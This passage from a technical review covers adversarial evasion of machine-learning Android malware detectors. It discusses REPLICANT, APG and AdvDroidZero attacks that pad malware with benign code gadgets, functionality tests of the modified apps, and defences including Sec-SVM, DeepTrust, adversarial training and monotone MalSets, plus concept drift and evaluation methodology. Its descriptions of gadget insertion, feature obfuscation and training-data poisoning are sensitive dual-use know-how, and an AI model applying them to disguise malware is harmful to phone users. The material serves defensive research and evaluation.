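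The attack is hindered more when the surrogate and target use different features than when they are different types of detector. If they use the same features, a gadget still changes the feature vector in the way the policy learned, though the target may weight the change differently. If the target uses RAMDA's short feature list, many gadgets change none of the features on it. A policy trained on RAMDA's features has learned from only a small part of the features that a Drebin-style target uses.

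The policy's advantage over finished apps comes partly from having more attempts, since it gets up to twenty submissions and a finished app gets one. It overtook the finished apps within three queries on average, so its first submissions were no better and perhaps worse. The comparison still tests what McFadden and colleagues set out to test, which is the ability to continue after a rejection. But the gap between 78.8% and 43.3% would probably shrink if the older method could also submit twenty different finished versions of each app.

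### What random choice achieved

Choosing gadgets at random evaded the target for 59.4% of the malware, about three quarters of REPLICANT's rate. This was slightly better than EvadeDroid and almost as good as AdvDroidZero. The simplest explanation is that most of the success comes from the gadgets themselves, not from how they are selected. Earlier researchers had collected them from benign apps for use in attacks of this kind, and McFadden and colleagues prevented the random strategy from choosing gadgets that added no new feature or conflicted with those already chosen.

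A smaller test supports this explanation. For Drebin features from a single training year, McFadden and colleagues reduced REPLICANT's capability set to the 662 changes that they had given AdvDroidZero. With a matched surrogate, REPLICANT's success rate fell from 95.5% to 76.6%. The loss of 18.9 points is about as large as the 19.4 points that separate REPLICANT from random choice in the main experiment. It still beat AdvDroidZero, which reached 51.8% with the same 662 changes and only 34.7% with the full set. (This is why AdvDroidZero had the smaller set in the main comparison, the one exception to equal capabilities.)

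The success of random choice should worry defenders more than REPLICANT's lead over APG, because it implies that an attacker with no skill in machine learning could evade these detectors more often than not, given twenty attempts. The attacker would still need a suitable stock of benign code gadgets and a tool that inserts them without breaking the app.

### How representative were the apps?

McFadden and colleagues tested only malware that all seven detectors had caught, which left out most of the malware. The detectors missed an average of 63.8% of 2022 malware, so the apps that all seven caught can make up at most about 36% of it. These apps probably contain strong signs of malice. If so, borderline malware that only some detectors catch would be easier to disguise, and REPLICANT's 78.8% success rate may be an underestimate for the malware that a typical detector catches. The age of the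 test apps has the opposite effect and inflates the rate. They came from the year after the target's training, and REPLICANT's success rate on malware from the training year was 70.0%.

All the apps came from one dataset, Hypercube, and one store. McFadden and colleagues chose Hypercube to avoid known faults in earlier collections, and they acknowledge that their success rates depend on it. Success rates can differ greatly between datasets. Scano and colleagues ran AdvDroidZero against Drebin on two other datasets, with forty queries per app. It succeeded on 84% of the malware in the dataset with test apps from 2018, and on 31% in the one with test apps from 2020 to 2022. The datasets also differ in size and label threshold, so the dates may not be the cause. REPLICANT's lead might be smaller or larger on data from another app market.

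### Did the modified apps work?

REPLICANT's results come from modified feature vectors. McFadden and colleagues calculated beforehand which features each gadget changes, then applied those changes to the malware's vector. This is more realistic than flipping arbitrary features because each gadget corresponds to real code. The method also made hundreds of thousands of attack runs feasible, but the experiment did not test whether the resulting apps would run.

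The feature vector an attacker calculates in advance may differ substantially from that of the finished app. When Scano and colleagues repaired and ran the original APG software to evade Drebin, its predictions averaged 5.0 changed features per app. The finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7 features on average because the transplantation tool had also imported supporting code that the predictions did not include. Against the hardened SVM, the prediction was 13.3 features and the actual number was 26.6. The repaired attack still evaded both detectors every time.

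A modified app that evades the classifier may no longer work as malware. To check for this, Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their modified apps on an emulator, a simulated phone. They call this a smoke test, which can reveal serious damage but doesn't exercise every function. Scano and colleagues later used a stricter test, in which they ran the original and the modified app on a real phone for four minutes, operated both the same way, and recorded calls to security-relevant API functions. The modified app passed if it did not crash, did not execute the inserted calls, and still made the calls recorded for the original.

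From 100 malicious apps, the original APG software built only four meant to evade Drebin and none meant to evade the hardened SVM, and none of the four ran. After one repair, every app could be built and installed, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues tested further ran. After a second repair, all 50 ran, and 32 of them passed the comparison of API calls according to the results table, or 38 according to the accompanying text. AdvDroidZero produced 66 installable apps out of 100, and only 28 of the 50 tested further kept their behaviour.

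Scano and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, also called DroidBreaker, for which 46 of 50 apps passed, so they had a reason to look for faults in the older tools. Differences in software versions might explain some of the early failures, and a missing API call does not prove that the malicious function has stopped working. But an app that crashes at startup is useless to a criminal regardless of who reports the crash, and the APG apps needed two repairs before they stopped crashing at startup.

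Broken apps can lower a success rate considerably. Scano and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying the share of apps that evade the detector by the share that still work. For AdvDroidZero against Drebin, this reduces 84% to 48% on the first dataset and 31% to 18% on the second. Applying the repaired APG's rate of 32 in 50 to REPLICANT would give

0.788 × 0.64 ≈ 0.50

or about 50%. This is only an illustration. REPLICANT may insert a different number of gadgets, and its rules against conflicting code may prevent some failures. The true figure could be higher or lower, and finding it would require building and running a sample of the modified apps.

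Scano and colleagues submitted real modified apps to VirusTotal, with a limit of ten queries per app. Their attack, which combines additions with obfuscation, reduced the average share of engines that flagged an app from 27% to 13%. Signing the unchanged app with a new certificate, which gives the file a different fingerprint, was enough to lower the share to 22%. With about 70 engines, 13% is roughly nine detections, so the app would still count as malware under the labelling rules of *TESSERACT* and Hypercube.

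## Which defences make evasion harder, and what do they cost?

Additive attacks work because adding benign features to malware lowers its malware score. A defender can limit how much any one feature lowers the score, stop features from lowering it at all, or train the detector on padded malware. According to *PAD* (2023), attackers broke most early defences, including ones that transformed the input or randomised the classifier. A defence therefore has to hold against an attacker who adapts to it. Even then, it may leave users worse off if it makes the detector miss more unmodified malware or flag more benign apps.

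### Spreading the evidence over more features

In the toy detector, the trojan that scores 4.5 has to lose 2.5 points to pass as benign, and three additions worth −1.0 each are enough. If no benign feature could take off more than 0.25, the trojan's author would need ten additions. For a linear detector in general, let m be the amount by which the malware's score exceeds the threshold, and b the most that one added feature can subtract. Then

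number of features the attacker must add ≥ m / b

Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin's linear SVM, relies on this inequality. Its training limits the weights, so the detector has to use many weak features rather than a few strong ones. The limits also apply to malicious features, so m can shrink along with b. Evasion becomes harder only if m shrinks proportionally less than b.

Attackers also insert whole gadgets, each of which can add many features at once. Scano and colleagues' repaired attack had to change more features against Sec-SVM than against Drebin, but still evaded both every time. In tests by McFadden and colleagues with a matched surrogate and twenty queries, random additions evaded Sec-SVM for 54.3% of malware, compared with 74.2% for the ordinary SVM, but REPLICANT still evaded Sec-SVM for 98.2%. Sec-SVM therefore mainly hinders attackers who choose their additions badly.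 It also performs worse on unmodified apps, with an F1 of 26.9 against 30.5 for Drebin in a 30-month test by Herzog and colleagues.

### Combining several models

Whether several detectors together are harder to fool than one depends on how the operator combines their verdicts. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with the same pair of neural networks. One network had ordinary training. The other was trained on labels that mixed each original 0 or 1 with a random forest's estimate, which discourages overconfident verdicts.

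The attacker could change up to 25 features and saw the confidence score after each attempt. Under this attack, the two networks individually caught 15.3% and 16.4% of the malware. Averaging their scores lowered detection to 14.7%. With an average, the attacker has only one score to lower, and a large drop in one network's score can outweigh the other's correct classification.

Arranging the networks in a cascade raised the figure to 22.2%. The cascade accepts the first network's verdict if that network is confident the app is malware. Otherwise it turns to the second network, and returns to the first if the second finds nothing. With the thresholds in this test, the procedure flags an app whenever at least one of the networks would flag it alone, so the attacker has to fool both. An honest app has to satisfy both as well, and the false-positive rate was 0.88%, compared with 0.38% for averaging.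 (The published results for two other networks don't fit this logic. In one case the cascade raises fewer false alarms than its first network alone, so two rows may be in the wrong order.)

The full system, also called DeepTrust, won the feature-space track of an Android malware competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and excluded any with a false-positive rate above 1%. The attacker knew the Drebin features, saw the confidence scores and could make unlimited queries.

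DeepTrust uses two networks, one with strong and one with weak adversarial training. It classifies an app as malware if the strong network scores it at 0.78 or more. Otherwise, the weak network can flag the app as malware, or clear it if a further check against known benign apps also indicates that it is benign. If the weak network does neither, DeepTrust applies the usual threshold of 0.5 to the strong network's score.

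The table shows recall on the malicious apps, not ASR.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Its strong network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Its weak network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
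| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

After 100 changes, DeepTrust caught nearly four times as much malware as Sec-SVM but still missed four in five malicious apps. Much of the improvement comes from the strong network, which on its own did even better than DeepTrust at 25 changes but exceeded the false-alarm limit. The cascade brought false alarms under that limit and helped most against large modifications.

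In another track, the attacker altered real apps without knowing the model or its features. DeepTrust, which was not an official entrant in that track, caught 77.7% of the modified malware, almost as much as without an attack, while Sec-SVM caught 11.7%. Over four test periods from 2020 to 2022, DeepTrust's area under time (AUT) for F1 was slightly lower than Drebin's, at 0.782 against 0.793.

### Training on modified malware

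The strong network's robustness comes largely from adversarial training. In the toy example, the defender would pad the trojan with a map, an in-app purchase and a cloud backup, label it as malware, and add it to the training set. For the model to classify it correctly, training has to raise the weights of the malicious features or move the weights of the three benign features towards zero.

Formally, adversarial training looks for the detector weights φ that solve

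min over φ: average over training apps (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x): loss(detector(x′), y) ]

Here x is an app's feature vector, y is its label, and Δ(x) is the set of versions of the app that an attacker could produce. The loss grows as the detector's output gets further from the correct label. The inner step finds the version of each app with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the loss on those versions.

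Adversarial training teaches a detector using app versions modified to evade it. Nobody can search every version of every app, so an attack program looks for evasive ones, and the detector's robustness depends on how thorough that program is. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) combined adversarial training with an ensemble and reported an average accuracy of 98.49% against attackers with partial knowledge of the defence. However, the defender in that test had a considerable advantage because it also had some knowledge of the attack.

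McFadden and colleagues carried out the inner step with REPLICANT. They extended a 15-round procedure from Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *How to train your antivirus*, who worked on a commercial antivirus model for Windows malware that uses dynamic analysis. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train a new REPLICANT policy against the current detector. This version of the attacker sees the detector's score after every added gadget and earns a reward for lowering it.
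2. Keep every distinct modified app that evades the detector at any point during the policy's training.
3. Add these apps to the detector's training set, labelled as malware, and retrain the detector.

Successful evasions become rarer as the detector hardens. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new evasions fell sharply after five rounds, so McFadden and colleagues doubled the attacker's training every five rounds.

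They also hardened the same seven detectors with samples from APG. The hardened detectors all used Drebin features. Both attackers had full access to them and modified malware from the two years after the training year to evade detection. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Detector | REPLICANT attacks, trained on REPLICANT | REPLICANT attacks, trained on APG | APG attacks, trained on REPLICANT | APG attacks, trained on APG |
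|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's samples also protected most detectors against APG, although APG still got half of the malware past HCC. Training on APG's samples left the detectors much more vulnerable to REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the samples are. APG makes the same greedy choices every time, so its samples contain few different gadgets. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is still learning, and the procedure keeps all those that work.

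Testing a defence against only one attack can be misleading. After the random forest was trained on APG's samples, APG helped only 7.8% of malware evade it, but REPLICANT helped 77.4% do so.

The hardened detectors were worse on unmodified apps at first. Training on REPLICANT's samples reduced the mean F1 in the first test month from 80.4 to 74.8, and training on APG's reduced it to 77.3. Sec-SVM's F1 fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8 with REPLICANT's samples, while DeepDrebin's did not fall. Over three years without updates, however, the detectors hardened with REPLICANT had a slightly higher mean AUT of F1 than the originals (29.5 against 26.7). McFadden and colleagues suggest that the modified apps helped the detectors generalise to later malware. But operators do update their detectors, and the effects of hardening may not last when they do.

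### What adversarial training depends on

Those results assume that the attacker has the same gadgets as the defender. McFadden and colleagues tested this assumption by withholding half of the gadgets from training. When the attacker was limited to the half used in training, REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened with its own samples 8.7% of the time. As the attacker received the withheld gadgets in five steps, its success rate rose to 91.3%. For detectors hardened with APG's samples, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

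The detectors had evidently learned to discount particular additions without becoming robust to additions in general. This is a serious weakness because anyone can take code from a benign app that the defender never used. Hardening the detector again with newly collected gadgets only helps against those gadgets. However, the test favoured the attacker, who had full access to each detector's scores. An attacker limited to twenty yes-or-no answers would probably have a success rate below 91.3%.

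In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the data, features, classifier and training settings on Android, and found that robustness depends mainly on whether training changes the same features that attackers later change. By this account, gadgets with unfamiliar features would be the natural way around a hardened detector. The smoothness of the decision boundary, which researchers often emphasise in image recognition, mattered less.

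The type of classifier also affects how well training on modified apps works. A linear model has one weight per feature for all apps, so correcting it for a new modified app can undo an earlier correction. A nonlinear model can treat a feature differently depending on which other features are present. In McFadden and colleagues' table, APG still evaded the linear SVM every time after 15 rounds of training on APG's own samples, which seems to confirm this. But the same model became fairly robust when it trained on REPLICANT's samples, so a linear model can benefit if the examples are varied enough.

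Bostani and colleagues found that the proportion of modified apps in training determines the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Contrary to some earlier work, they found that adding more modified apps can bring a real benefit. When Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used their most extreme attack settings in training, recall on unmodified malware fell below 50%, probably because the modified vectors no longer resembled real apps.

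Bostani and colleagues found that training a detector only on modifications that leave a working app helps preserve accuracy on clean apps, but makes the detector more robust only under some conditions. Compact feature lists in which most entries apply to many apps also make adversarial training more effective, provided the model and the training attack suit them. Such lists leave fewer unexplored combinations for an attacker to find.

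### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A monotone detector avoids the problem of unfamiliar gadgets because no addition can lower its score. For a linear detector, it is enough to make every weight zero or positive. Let S be the set of features in a malicious app and A the features that the attacker adds. Then

score(S ∪ A) = score(S) + Σ w(s), over all s in A that are not already in S

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so score(S ∪ A) ≥ score(S). If the original app was above the threshold, the modified one is too. The proof holds for any number of additions, including ones the defender has never seen, and even if the attacker knows every weight.

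The same reasoning applies to a neural network if every weight is non-negative and every other step in the calculation is non-decreasing. It also applies to boosted trees (small decision trees whose outputs the model adds together) if no tree's output can fall when a feature appears. Herzog and colleagues cite a proof by Gimenez and colleagues that a detector can resist all additive attacks only if it has a monotone classifier at its core.

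Setting the toy detector's negative weights to zero gives

score = 2.0 × (sends SMS) + 1.0 × (reads contacts) + 1.5 × (contacts an unknown server)

The monotone detector gives the trojan a score of 4.5 with or without the map, the in-app purchase and the cloud backup, so the attack fails. But it would also flag a harmless messaging app that sends texts, reads contacts, connects to a small company's unfamiliar server, shares locations on a map, sells stickers and backs up conversations. That app would also score 4.5, up from the 1.5 that let it pass the original detector.

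The padded trojan and the messaging app have exactly the same six features, so a detector must flag both or pass both, whatever weights it uses. The operator could raise the threshold to 4.5 to let the messaging app pass, but then even the unmodified trojan would pass.

### How MalSets reduces the loss

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to recover some of the accuracy that monotone detectors lose. They started from DeepDrebin, whose first layer sums an app's strings, so added benign strings can outweigh malicious ones.

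MalSets first replaces the summation with max pooling. A small network converts each string separately into 200 numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's strings. Suppose there were only two positions, and the network gave (0.9, 0.1) for sending texts, (0.4, 0.2) for reading contacts and (0.0, 0.8) for displaying a map. The trojan's pooled values would be (0.9, 0.2) without the map and (0.9, 0.8) with it. Adding the map cannot reduce the 0.9 from sending texts.

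It can still help the attacker if the last layer counts the second value as benign. With weights of 3 and −2, the score falls from 2.3 to 1.1. With weights of 3 and 0.5, it rises from 2.8 to 3.1. MalSets therefore has a non-negative head, a final layer whose weights cannot be negative. If r_j(S) is the pooled value in position j, then

r_j(S ∪ A) = max(r_j(S), r_j(A)) ≥ r_j(S)

score(S) = c + Σ w_j × r_j(S), with every w_j ≥ 0 and c a constant

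so the score cannot fall when A is added. Only the final layer needs this restriction. The network that processes each string can use negative weights, which lets it learn more complicated patterns than a fully non-negative network.

The other change is an open vocabulary, which lets MalSets use as evidence a network address or component name that first appears after training. MalSets passes each string through a general text encoder, a model that converts text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A fixed vocabulary is a serious limitation, because 85% of the distinct strings in Herzog and colleagues' test period never occurred in the training year.

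Herzog and colleagues trained each version on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 labelled apps, and tested it from July 2022 to December 2024. An attacker using APG had full knowledge of the model and could add up to 100 gadgets to each app.

| Version | F1 without attack | APG's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100.0% |
| Separate network for each string, summed | 40.9 | 99.9% |
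| Max pooling instead of the sum | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Text encoder, same 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 97.1% |
| Text encoder, all strings | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Non-negative head (MalSets) | 38.4 | 0.0% |

Max pooling and the open vocabulary improved detection but did little to stop APG. The encoder reduced F1 until it could use strings outside the fixed list. Only the non-negative head stopped APG, but it lowered performance by 9.7 points. Four weaker attacks also failed every time against MalSets, as expected from the proof, and so did APG when its modified apps were added to the monthly training data.

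The choice of encoder mattered little, so MalSets doesn't depend on a particular company's language model. Three alternatives, including a simple hash of short character sequences, gave F1 scores between 48.1 and 49.1 before Herzog and colleagues added the non-negative head.

### The price on unmodified apps

Herzog and colleagues compared several monotone detectors with unrestricted versions of the same design. The losses are relative, and rounding explains small differences from the F1 scores shown.

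| Design | Unrestricted F1 | Monotone F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |

The neural network lost the most because the restriction applied to every layer. When only the final layer was restricted, F1 still fell to 17.5, and APG evaded the network every time because added features could lower the values in earlier layers.

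A small relative loss can mislead when the unrestricted version was already poor. A version of MalSets that sums its values instead of taking the maximum lost only about 4%, from 37.8 to 36.3, but it still detected less than MalSets. The final F1 matters more to an operator, and on that measure MalSets was far ahead of the monotone boosted trees and slightly ahead of the ordinary DeepDrebin. DRMD, which attackers can evade, reached 43.6, so an operator who expects no additive attacks would do better with DRMD or the unrestricted version of MalSets.

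Much of the loss comes from benign apps that contain every feature the detector finds in some piece of malware, like the messaging app in the toy example. A monotone detector has to score such an app at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues found that this conflict affected 32% of malware when the detector's vocabulary had 10,000 strings, 14% when it had 100,000 and 3% when it included all strings. A larger vocabulary gives the detector more features that can distinguish benign apps from malware, so an open vocabulary suits a monotone design.

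Monotonicity also made MalSets' confidence scores less reliable. Herzog and colleagues measured how well confidence separates correct verdicts from mistakes, and found that the error rose from 4.2 to 6.7 with the non-negative head. This matters to an operator who sends only doubtful apps to human analysts.

Every detector scored low in this test, partly because the data are difficult and the labels require only two antivirus engines to agree. A detector with an F1 of 38.4 still misses many malicious apps, raises many false alarms, or both. Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on only one dataset, from Google Play, so its lead over other monotone detectors may differ on other datasets.

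### What monotonicity leaves open

The proof requires that every original feature remains in the modified app. An attacker who removes malicious features can lower a monotone detector's score. In the toy example, the trojan's author could call the contacts function in a way that static analysis does not recognise, and encrypt the server's address. The trojan would still do everything it did before, but the detector would find only the SMS feature:

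4.5 − 1.0 − 1.5 = 2.0

Criminals already use obfuscation that keeps a trojan's score from exceeding the detection threshold. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removing and obfuscating features are feasible, but exclude both from their experiments. They describe removing malicious features from a working app without breaking its malicious functions as an open problem. Their zero success rate therefore applies only to attacks that only add features. *PAD* reports a similar limitation in some earlier models, which could stop attacks that only added features or only removed them, but not attacks that did both.

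Monotonicity does not prevent poisoning either. It restricts the sign of the weights, but their size still depends on the training data. If an attacker added enough harmless apps that send texts to the benign training data, training could reduce the toy detector's SMS weight from 2.0 to 0.4. The detector would still be monotone, but the trojan that sends texts and contacts an unknown server would score 1.9 instead of 3.5 and pass unmodified.

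## Why do detectors get worse after they are deployed?

Detectors lose accuracy even when nobody attacks them, because they are trained on apps from one period and have to classify apps from a later one. McFadden and colleagues measured this loss on unmodified apps from the Hypercube dataset. They trained seven detectors on Drebin features and did not update them for three years.

| Detector | F1 in first month | Three-year AUT of F1 |
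|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 25.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7 | 24.7 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 23.5 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 24.7 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 23.9 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 28.6 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 36.0 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 26.7 |

A detector's score at launch is a poor predictor of how well it will perform over time. The random forest performed best in the first month but worst over three years, and DRMD did the reverse.

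The three-year figure is an average that includes the early months, so F1 in the later months was probably lower still. The decline also seems to start quickly. In 2022, the year after the first training period, the detectors' average miss rate of 63.8% meant a recall of 36.2%, which limits F1 to 53 even without false alarms:

2 × 1 × 0.362 / (1 + 0.362) = 0.53

Other datasets show smaller losses. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier detector, trained on a full year of data, whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. In their own experiments, Sabbah and colleagues trained models on one year and tested them on others, using nine learning algorithms and both static and dynamic features, and found widespread drift. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the features and how the data was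 collected, although they left every algorithm on its default settings. Two large language models, each given a few labelled examples, did not fully avoid drift either.

### Three ways the data can change

Let x be an app's feature vector and y its label. The detector learns from the combinations of x and y in its training period, and these can change in three ways.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the mix of feature vectors, while P(y|x), the probability that an app with given features is malicious, stays the same. Suppose a developer rewrites a premium-text trojan with newer API calls. It is still malware, but its new feature vector is rare or absent in the detector's training data.

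**Prior shift** is a change in P(y), the share of apps that are malware, while the characteristics of malicious and benign apps stay the same. If malware falls from 10% of all apps to 5%, a detector with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1% keeps both rates, but its precision drops from 91% to 83% because it catches less malware and wrongly flags slightly more benign apps.

**A change in the feature-label relation** is a change in P(y|x). At first, an app that sends texts and reads contacts might almost always be a benign messaging app. Then a new spyware family appears that reads the victim's contacts and sends them out by text. It has the same two features, so that feature vector now often indicates malware. Even if the toy detector learned the old relation perfectly, it will label the spyware benign.

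Researchers don't agree on names for these changes. Sabbah and colleagues call a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift, a change in P(y|x) alone "real" drift, and a mixture "hybrid". In this report, "concept drift" includes all three.

The categories also overlap, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(malware | x) = P(x | malware) × P(malware) / P(x)

Prior shift, a change in the proportion of apps that are malicious, can change the relation between features and labels even if malicious and benign apps look the same as before. For example, a feature vector might occur in 20% of malicious apps and 1% of benign ones. When 10% of apps are malicious, the probability that an app with this vector is malware is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.009), or 69%. When 5% are malicious, the probability is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0095), or 51%.

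### What changes in the apps

New versions of Android add functions and permissions, which developers gradually adopt. Developers also write new components and connect their apps to new servers, which helps explain why 85% of the distinct strings in Hypercube's test period were absent from the training year.

That figure overstates the problem. Herzog and colleagues found that a 10,000-string vocabulary covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period. Coverage probably fell so little because most of the new strings are component names and addresses that occur in very few apps, which a short vocabulary would have left out anyway. Some new strings are still useful, since MalSets detected more malware once it could use them. In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) retrained the feature extractor along with the classifier whenever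 they detected drift. Their F1 was 22 percentage points higher than that of earlier approaches on Drebin's dataset, and 9 points higher on a set of AndroZoo apps. This suggests that the list of features goes out of date as well as the weights.

The mix of malware families changes too, and it can account for most of a detector's decline. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, studied Transcendent, a dataset of apps from 2014 to 2018. They kept only its five largest malware families, after checking that a detector still declined in much the same way. For each test month they then compared three linear SVMs:

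- a baseline, trained on the first six months of the dataset
- a second model, trained on the same apps plus half of the apps from the test month
- a third model, trained on the same apps plus only the malware from that half

All three models classified the other half of the month. If the second model does much better than the baseline, the month contains something that the baseline's training data lacked. The gap between these two models widened fastest in months 25, 31 and 52. The extra malware that the second model caught came from the Airpush family in month 25, and from the Airpush and Dnotua families in the other two months. When Chow and colleagues added later Dnotua samples to the original six months of training data, detection improved considerably.

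The third model was trained without any of the month's benign apps, yet it did almost as well as the second. Changes in benign apps therefore contributed little to the decline. Pendlebury and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion earlier.

These results are persuasive for this dataset and this type of detector, but the two families are unlikely to matter as much elsewhere. Ceschin and colleagues compared 54 families that occur both in Drebin's dataset, mostly from 2011 and 2012, and in their AndroZoo apps from 2016 to 2018, and found that the families' shares were very different in the two periods. Airpush is also adware, so missing it probably does less harm than missing a banking trojan, though F1 counts both mistakes equally.

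Families that a detector already knows can also change. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that use an app's function-call graph to sort it into one of five classes, such as adware, trojan or benign. Such classifiers reach an accuracy of over 94% on the standard test, but accuracy fell by up to 45% when the test apps were unfamiliar variants from the same broad classes. The adware in the training set was Airpush, for instance, while the adware in the new test was StartApp. Tran and colleagues had too few suitable apps to build a version of the test ordered by date, so their result shows how much unfamiliar variants can reduce accuracy but not how quickly such variants appear.

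### The TESSERACT rules

How fast a detector seems to age depends heavily on the test. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic one:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same stretch of time.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be realistic.

A random split breaks the first rule because it puts apps from every year in both the training and test sets. The detector then trains on malware families that did not exist when it would have been deployed, and recognises other members of those families in the test, so the results don't show ageing. Breaking the second rule means the detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example when the malware is from 2013 and the benign apps are from 2016.

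A 2024 extended version of *TESSERACT* applied the rules to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Pendlebury and colleagues found that removing these biases lowered the performance of well-known detectors by up to 50%.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of malware. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow and colleagues drew several samples of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. Two of the samples had 19,645 malicious apps each but different numbers of benign ones. Drebin's average AUT was 0.59 when 42% of the apps were malicious and 0.43 when 10% were. So if the share of malware in a test falls from year to year, F1 will fall even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. If the share rises, F1 can stay up while the detector gets worse.

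### What the rules left open

Two datasets can follow all three rules and still give very different results. Over one-year test periods, Drebin's average AUT was 0.88 on the dataset that accompanied APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues looked for the reasons and recommended further rules.

**App markets.** Drebin reached an F1 of 0.776 when the training and test apps all came from Google Play, but only 0.265 when it trained on Google Play apps and classified apps from other markets. The most misleading design takes benign apps from one source and malware from another. Drebin scored 0.899 with this design, but its F1 fell to 0.082 when Chow and colleagues swapped the two sources in the test set, because it had mainly learned to recognise where an app came from. The APIGraph dataset has this fault, since almost all of its benign apps come from Google Play and about 82% of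 its malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive. Chow and colleagues recommend taking benign apps and malware from the same market, and reporting results for each market separately if there are several.

There is no record of when a piece of malware was finished, so researchers need a substitute date. One option is the date stored in the app's code file, but malware authors can alter it, and Android's development tools have omitted it by default since about 2016. Ceschin and colleagues instead used the date on which VirusTotal first received the app. Some of these dates are too late for the apps in Drebin's dataset, which were all collected by October 2012, because VirusTotal first received 37 of them in 2013 or 2014. Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal's dates with the dates on which apps appeared on Google Play. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates matched the Google Play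 dates no better than random later dates would have.

A wrong date can distort the results in either direction. If old malware gets a recent date, the test includes malware that the detector can already recognize, and the detector seems to get worse slowly. But old malware does come back, as companies confirmed to Chow and colleagues. If researchers date such an app by its creation, they leave it out of the period in which users encounter it, and the detector seems to get worse too fast. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using the date on which an app appeared in its market.

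**The choice of years.** On Transcendent, Drebin's AUT was 0.63 when it trained on apps from 2016 and classified those from 2017, but 0.80 when both years were one later. MalScan, a detector based on function-call graphs, beat Drebin in the later pair of years and lost to it in the three earlier pairs. A researcher who had tested only the last pair would have chosen MalScan. Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck. They propose repeating the test for each training year and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the resulting AUTs:

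A-AUT = (mean, standard deviation) of AUT₁, AUT₂, …, AUTₖ

Here k is the number of training periods. On Transcendent, this gives Drebin an average of 0.72 with a spread of 0.06, and MalScan an average of 0.56 with a spread of 0.16, so Drebin was better on average and more consistent.

McFadden and colleagues' detectors missed 63.8% of 2022 malware when apps were labeled malicious if at least two antivirus engines flagged them, and 46.9% when the threshold was four. The miss rate was lower only because the task was easier. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags.

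The threshold can also change how steep the decline looks. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the APIGraph dataset with lower thresholds and tested HCC on it:

| Threshold | AUT, whole test period | AUT, last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 engines (original dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 engines | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 engines | 0.77 | 0.68 |

HCC seems hardly to age with a labelling threshold of 15, but it clearly declines with a threshold of two. The same experiment on Transcendent showed no significant difference over the whole period, so the effect of the threshold depends on the dataset. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two because earlier work found it to be the lowest that gives stable labels.

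Chow and colleagues also ask researchers to justify the number of apps they use. The group's own sample of almost 27,000 Google Play apps, chosen without regard to whether they were malicious, contained only 206 malicious ones, and no detector's average AUT was above 0.11. They therefore calculate how many malicious apps a representative sample needs, then add nine benign apps for each.

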